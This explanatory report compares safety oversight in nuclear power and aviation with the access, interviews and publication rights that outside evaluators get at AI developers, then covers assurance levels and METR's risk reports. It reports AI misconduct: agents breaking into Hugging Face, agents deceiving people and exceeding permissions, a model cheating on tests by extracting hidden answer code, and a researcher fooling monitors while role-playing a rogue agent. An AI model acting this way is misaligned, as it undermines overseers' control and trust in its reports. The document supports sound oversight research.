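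The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. That was more than three years after INPO's first complaints, and it happened only after the NRC had closed the plant, though industry members took the episode as proof of INPO's clout.

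By the industry's own figures, performance improved greatly. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven. Progress has since become harder. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO was struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures.

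INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and utilities had a financial reason to improve because they earn more from a plant that runs without interruption. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the utilities' teams most of the credit. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

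The inspections missed severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the industry learned about in 2002. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had all other plants study the case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily settle that argument because the grades are secret.

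### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The oil spill commission also praised an aviation arrangement that later failed. The FAA relies on employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to approve technical data on its behalf. The commission considered this a good way for government and industry to share scarce experts, and the engineers knew the aircraft better than most officials could.

The FAA once individually appointed the engineers who acted for it inside Boeing, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them. The US House transportation committee examined the consequences in its 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not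 tell the FAA about this result, and it got the agency to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings later activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted as FAA representatives, and 39 per cent of those who responded reported undue pressure. The arrangement gave them a conflict of interest, because they were supposed to tell the regulator about problems that could delay Boeing's product while Boeing controlled their pay and careers. INPO also borrows inspectors from industry, but never from the utility under inspection.

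Delegation was only partly to blame for the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator with more in-house engineers might have been deceived too. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that delegation was basically sound. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if it wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, a serious mistake that had nothing to do with delegation. Between the two crashes, American pilots complained about the MAX to NASA's reporting system, and one captain called the flight manual almost criminally insufficient.

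Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects and assign them advisers from its own staff.

### Could AI developers copy these arrangements?

A protected reporting channel is harder to build when an industry has only a handful of leading companies. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, which helps keep any one pilot anonymous. A report about an unusual failure in training a frontier model might identify the developer to any competent rival, even if it named no one. The recipient could delay such reports or combine several into one warning, but that would make the warning slower and vaguer.

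Immunity would also have to work differently. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, notices that its biology filter has been off for a week. The engineer has no licence to lose but could be fired, so the reporting channel would need to protect people from their employer as well as from the government. Reports should go to a body that cannot punish the company. The nearest equivalents to NASA are government institutes that test models but cannot issue fines.

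People can report only what they recognise as a failure. Even aviation lacked a standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, and Homendy told Congress that FAA reviewers could disagree about the collision risk in the same event. AI has far fewer agreed measures, and a developer can overlook a failure as serious as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. AI would therefore need something to supplement voluntary reports, as radar does in aviation. Logs of what AI agents do could serve this purpose if someone searched them even when nobody had complained.

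INPO's peer inspections would be even harder to copy. Nuclear utilities mostly did not compete with one another when they founded INPO, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. A similar arrangement in AI could mean OpenAI's engineers reading Anthropic's training records. The oil spill commission foresaw a milder form of this problem in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and worry about exposing secrets to competitors. It also noted that oil executives would want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. An inspection body for AI could avoid part of the problem by examining only safeguards and the handling of incidents, or by hiring former employees instead of borrowing current ones.

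They would also need something measurable to grade. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses at plants built to a small number of known designs. AI developers have no settled engineering standard, so a chief executive could more easily dispute a low grade.

AI developers are also less exposed to one another's accidents than nuclear operators are. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. No AI accident has had a comparable effect, and a developer may expect to gain customers when a rival fails. Developers can still learn from one another's failures when these are public, as Anthropic did from the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

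Without a credible regulator, even a well-designed scheme could become a way to avoid scrutiny. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". AI developers in the United States need no licence comparable to a nuclear operator's, so an AI version of INPO would have no regulator like the NRC to turn to if a company ignored its findings.

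Developers have begun to share some information in confidence. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help companies warn each other of dangers, which airlines had no system for doing in 1974. But the companies run the Forum, and the agreement does not provide for inspections or grades. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about AI security threats, a narrower purpose than learning from developers' own mistakes.

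OpenAI and Anthropic also tried a limited form of peer review in 2025. Each tested the other's publicly available models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Neither looked at how the other managed safety, which is most of what an INPO team examines at a nuclear plant.

California has gone further by making reports compulsory. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general, not the emergency office, brings cases against companies that break the law. However, SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA rules that bar the agency from using reports made to NASA in enforcement, so a developer that reports an incident may be giving the attorney general evidence against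 itself.

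## What may outside evaluators see, whom may they question and what may they publish?

A duty to report incidents covers only the failures that a developer has noticed. Outside evaluators can look for failures the developer missed, but only within the limits of their agreement with it. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for evaluators' staff to work inside the companies. The terms vary widely, even between evaluators working at the same company.

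### Kinds of access

Most outside testing has relied on roughly the access a customer has, with evaluators sending prompts to a finished model and studying its replies. This "black-box" access exposes little of the developer's technology. Evaluators can use it to show that a model will help with a cyberattack, but it is a poor way to find out why. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators also need to examine a model's internals to uncover latent risks, which requires access to its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or to the calculations it performs while answering. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that such access gives stronger assurance because evaluators can check both whether a model behaves well and why.

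Evaluators can also study how the developer trained the model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can keep transcripts of the tasks it practised and the rewards it received. Apollo Research wants third parties to examine these, along with the developer's response to any warning signs. In September 2026 Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

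GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September 2026, argues that the danger from a frontier model depends partly on how its developer uses and governs it internally. It therefore recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. They should assess at least how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The paper also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

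In the invented case of Larkfield, whose biology filter was off for a week, the Tern Institute could find through black-box access that some dangerous requests got through. Access to the internals might show whether the model had detected that those requests were dangerous and answered anyway, and the training records might show that Larkfield had rewarded it for doing so. Tern would learn of the week without a filter only from the incident log, and might need to talk to an engineer to learn that a manager had known about it.

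### Early evaluations came with few rights

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first work on frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude, as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and nobody formally expected the work to influence whether the companies released the models. METR asked people not to describe the work as audits.

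A pilot review at OpenAI went much deeper but tightly limited what could be published. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they said they expected more transparency in future.

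METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

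OpenAI redacted non-public information from the evaluators' report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback, but said it lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced what they wrote and redacted. A contractual right to publish would not remove that pressure, because the evaluator would still want to be invited next time.

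### Bargaining over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that demand. The companies feared that evaluators who had worked inside one company would take its secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

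Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot was evidently an exception.

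These replies do not necessarily contradict the anonymous sources, who were describing what the companies had asked for earlier in the talks. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but if the developer could label any finding confidential, it could block publication of those it disliked.

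The evaluators made their own demands. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. But evaluators had little bargaining power, because no law required either company to give them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for their privileged access.

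### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, which differ in how much evaluators can see and how freely they can publish:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
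- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified,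 as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

News reports disagree about whether METR is barred from seeing some of Anthropic's information or only from publishing it. According to Reuters' fuller story, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as grounds for redaction. UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, also treats them as grounds for redaction. A privileged memo about an incident can inform METR's conclusions even if METR can't publish it, but if METR can't read the memo at all, it may not know what it has missed.

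SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Giving a new partner less access to secrets at first is reasonable. Requiring approval to publish is harder to defend, because redaction alone could protect the secrets. If a first-tier evaluator finds a serious error in a risk report, it needs permission from the company that made the error before it can tell the public.

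Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks this comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell predicts that METR's six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the internal reviews, training records and incident reports, so he thinks the arrangement should count as a pilot. He welcomed the access itself but objects to the size of the team. METR also lacks the regulatory power that bank examiners have, and is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

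### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each evaluator's access depends on its assessment. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

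| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can question |
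| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Excludes other training runs |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

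The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the companies' announcements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Both will explain the methods, the limitations and the questions Apollo could not assess.

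OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. It also cannot request a redaction simply because it dislikes a finding. It can redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

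METR's task is to search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

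Transluce will check how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, to examine how test results influence decisions to release models. That could be very useful for accountability, because a developer can run excellent tests and still ignore the results.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a team whose main job is to help the company's researchers is poorly placed to hold the company to account.

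### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo can question only the employees OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names. It cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a warning about a training run went unanswered for a month. Apollo could look for the warning in the monitoring records. If it finds the warning and can date the reply, it has proof that doesn't depend on the engineer's word. If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer is right. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that it refused to confirm something employees had said, and why this matters to the assessment, but not what the engineer claimed.

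This rule has some merit because employees can misremember, repeat rumours or misunderstand a project they know only slightly, and a published error could damage both the developer and the evaluator. But a request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what someone has said. If only three people worked on the training run, their manager may easily guess who spoke.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list of approved staff approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in private. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can use a set process to get company statements about things they have learned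 informally, but both procedures require them to go through the company.

### The pledge of employee-like access

Critics judged these agreements against a 12 September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. After Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Mowshowitz, the November announcement linked the agreements to OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's promise.

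The agreements give evaluators much less access than employees normally have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly drop. Korbak fears that OpenAI is hiring evaluators to do specific jobs, which would defeat the purpose of embedding them.

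Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate and gives each one different terms. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of the article's argument is based on the published terms. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards checking this as an evaluator's main job.

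OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so that the industry can establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo had called for "employee-equivalent access" in September but accepted the narrower terms as an ambitious first step. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones.

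The lack of a standard explains only part of the gap, though a short pilot is a sensible way to discover which terms work. By November, GovAI, METR and the evaluators' open letter had all described what good access would involve, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. There was also no standard when Altman made his promise. If OpenAI had said in September that it would begin with limited projects, the same four agreements would have looked like progress.

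### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

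The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already publicly promised access, and that nobody had a good answer.

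Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the messages OpenAI objected to. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person works on safety and the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished people for helping an investigation it had invited.

Whoever is right, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more cautious. An engineer could lose their job for telling an evaluator too much, but will probably face no consequences for saying too little. If the boundary is unclear, the safe choice is to answer narrowly and volunteer nothing. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety inside OpenAI. Nobody has measured such an effect, and doing so would be difficult because evaluators rarely know what employees have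 decided not to mention.

The restrictions on Apollo could increase this caution, since OpenAI will know whom Apollo interviews and may learn what they said. Private interviews would help. It would also help if developers told employees in writing, before the evaluators arrive, what they can share, and promised not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues leaves less doubt about whether employees may talk to METR, but it offers weaker protection than whistleblower laws can.

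### Which secrets deserve protection?

A developer has good reason to protect its model's weights. Someone who copied them could run the model without paying for it, remove its safeguards or publish it for anyone to use. Apollo accepts that theft is a serious concern but points out that the cybersecurity industry has solved similar problems.

The hardest cases involve information that is both dangerous to publish and central to the evaluator's argument. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercially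 sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

Both of McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but they support the same decision, so an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed. A company that wants to keep an advantage over its rivals can nearly always say that publishing its methods would speed up the race. A third party with access to the full report could decide whether each redaction was necessary, as a judge might do with documents that one side in a lawsuit wants to keep secret.

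Cotra gives a reason to publish as much evidence as possible. Financial auditors can report a brief opinion because they check companies' accounts against established standards. Research on whether humans could lose control of AI has no such standards, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop them while everyone must rely on opaque judgement. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, other researchers can't find its mistakes or improve its methods. Private access therefore helps the developer learn from its errors but helps the rest of the field much less.

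### How to examine secrets without spreading them

Graded access limits how many people know a secret. An evaluator checking a biology filter needs the filter's code and test results, but probably doesn't need to know how the developer made training cheaper. The danger is that the developer sets the limits on access before anyone knows where the problem is. The developer could reduce this danger by letting the evaluator request more access when it finds a lead, and publicly report any refusal.

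Evaluators who work on site can see material that the developer would never send them. During the summer pilot, the researchers could read OpenAI's code without taking a copy away. This protects files better than ideas, because evaluators remember what they have read. Interviews may also be less candid if an escort stays in the room. A developer could supervise the computers but let evaluators and employees talk alone.

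Evaluators can also protect secrets through their own procedures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its staff give each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even in conversations where both people know which model they mean. For each evaluation, METR makes a private copy of its software that only the people working on that evaluation can open. These measures mainly guard against accidental leaks and limit the damage if someone breaks into METR's systems, but they cannot fully address the concern that an evaluator will later join a rival.

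When a developer withholds information, a report can keep much of its value by stating whether the omission affects its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. Readers can see that METR considered the effect of the redactions, but they have to trust its judgement.

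Suppose Larkfield wants Tern to remove the 12 successful attacks from its report. Tern could omit their exact wording, which might help someone make a weapon, and still publish the number of successes, the general method and the test conditions. It could add that Larkfield asked for the removal and that Tern agreed with it. If Larkfield also wanted to hide the number of successes, Tern could write that it disagreed with a redaction that affected its main conclusion. Readers would then know to give less weight to Larkfield's own figure of 99 per cent.

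Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may also need to keep its test questions private, because a developer that has seen them could train its model to pass. They call the task of protecting both sides the problem of mutual privacy. For example, Larkfield can record Tern's 100 attacks if Tern sends them to Larkfield's servers, but Tern could copy or lose the weights if Larkfield sends its model to Tern's computers.

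One technical approach is to run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Larkfield and Tern first inspect and approve the program that will run there. The hardware then produces a cryptographic proof that it is running that program and nothing else. After both sides check the proof, Larkfield sends the encrypted model and Tern sends the questions. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed result and deletes the rest, so Larkfield never sees the questions and Tern never sees the model's weights.

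An enclave suits a fixed test with a simple score. It is much less useful for an open-ended investigation, in which evaluators read thousands of transcripts and decide what to ask next, and it does not help an engineer who is afraid to talk. Tern would also need to confirm that Larkfield had supplied the model its customers use. The enclave could compute a digital fingerprint of the model under test, but Tern would need access to Larkfield's live systems to get a trustworthy fingerprint of the model in service for comparison.

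## How much can an outside assessment establish?

An evaluator who tests a model for four days and one who spends a year inside the company might both report that they found no serious problem. Readers should have more confidence in the year-long investigation, but they need some way of knowing how much more. Auditors in other industries state whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for frontier AI of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

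### Four levels of assurance

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (usually weeks) | Several versions of one system, through black-box access, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Achievable now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
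| AAL-3, high (years) | All models in full; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

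An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This statement could be true even if a more skilled tester would have got such help. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, asks staff whether they follow the written policies, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. These steps can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they are unlikely to expose a training run that the company is hiding.

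AAL-3 auditors would look for hidden training runs by accounting for the company's computing power. If thousands of chips were busy for a month and the logs record no work for them, the company would need to explain what they were doing. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties. It is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat. The United States and China might assume this about each other's developers if they agreed on safety standards for them.

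Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 comes close to what AAL-2 requires, but to reach that level the auditor must also use the access to check the company's claims.

### Why audit the whole company?

An audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company that built it. Suppose the Tern Institute, the invented evaluator, confirms that the biology filter on Larkfield's public chatbot works. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of error that could follow:

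- Larkfield's researchers may use a more dangerous version of the model that has no filter.
- Larkfield may loosen the filter after Tern's tests.
- The filter may work in a single conversation but fail when a customer connects the model to tools and has it carry out a long series of steps.
- A thief may copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run it without the filter.

Tern's finding about the chatbot would be true in every case, but to judge Larkfield as a whole, Tern would also have to examine the company's other models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

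Even a sound conclusion about a whole company can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to be tied to stated conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. Under their proposal, auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, respond to each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the live system continuously. Anthropic has set a similar limit on one of its own conclusions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this would hold for later models only within a specified scope.

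It is hard to decide which changes to a model should void an audit. If every small update did, no audit would stay valid long enough to be useful. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to count, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for changes in a model's behaviour.

### Four companies in one month

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is a rare attempt to assess companies instead of single models. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

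Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning they write out before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR added its own tests and public evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In a separate project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because developers can monitor their written reasoning.

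METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, but had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could also have withdrawn before it approved the use of its information, without METR disclosing the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

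METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

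This exercise was probably at the upper end of AAL-1. Like an AAL-2 assessment, it covered several internal systems at each company and used records of past incidents. But AAL-2 requires an auditor to base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly, and METR relied on the companies for much of what it knew about internal use and monitoring. It also relied on their word that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. AAL-2 also requires some continuous monitoring, whereas METR's conclusions described a single month.

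METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the following months, and by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR ran a second exercise between August and October.

### A model that cheated on its tests

METR's more reassuring conclusions depended on the agents lacking certain abilities. In June 2026, METR found it could no longer reliably measure a leading model's abilities.

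METR usually reports a model's "50% time horizon", a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that typically take a human two hours. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model under the same test setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

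The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

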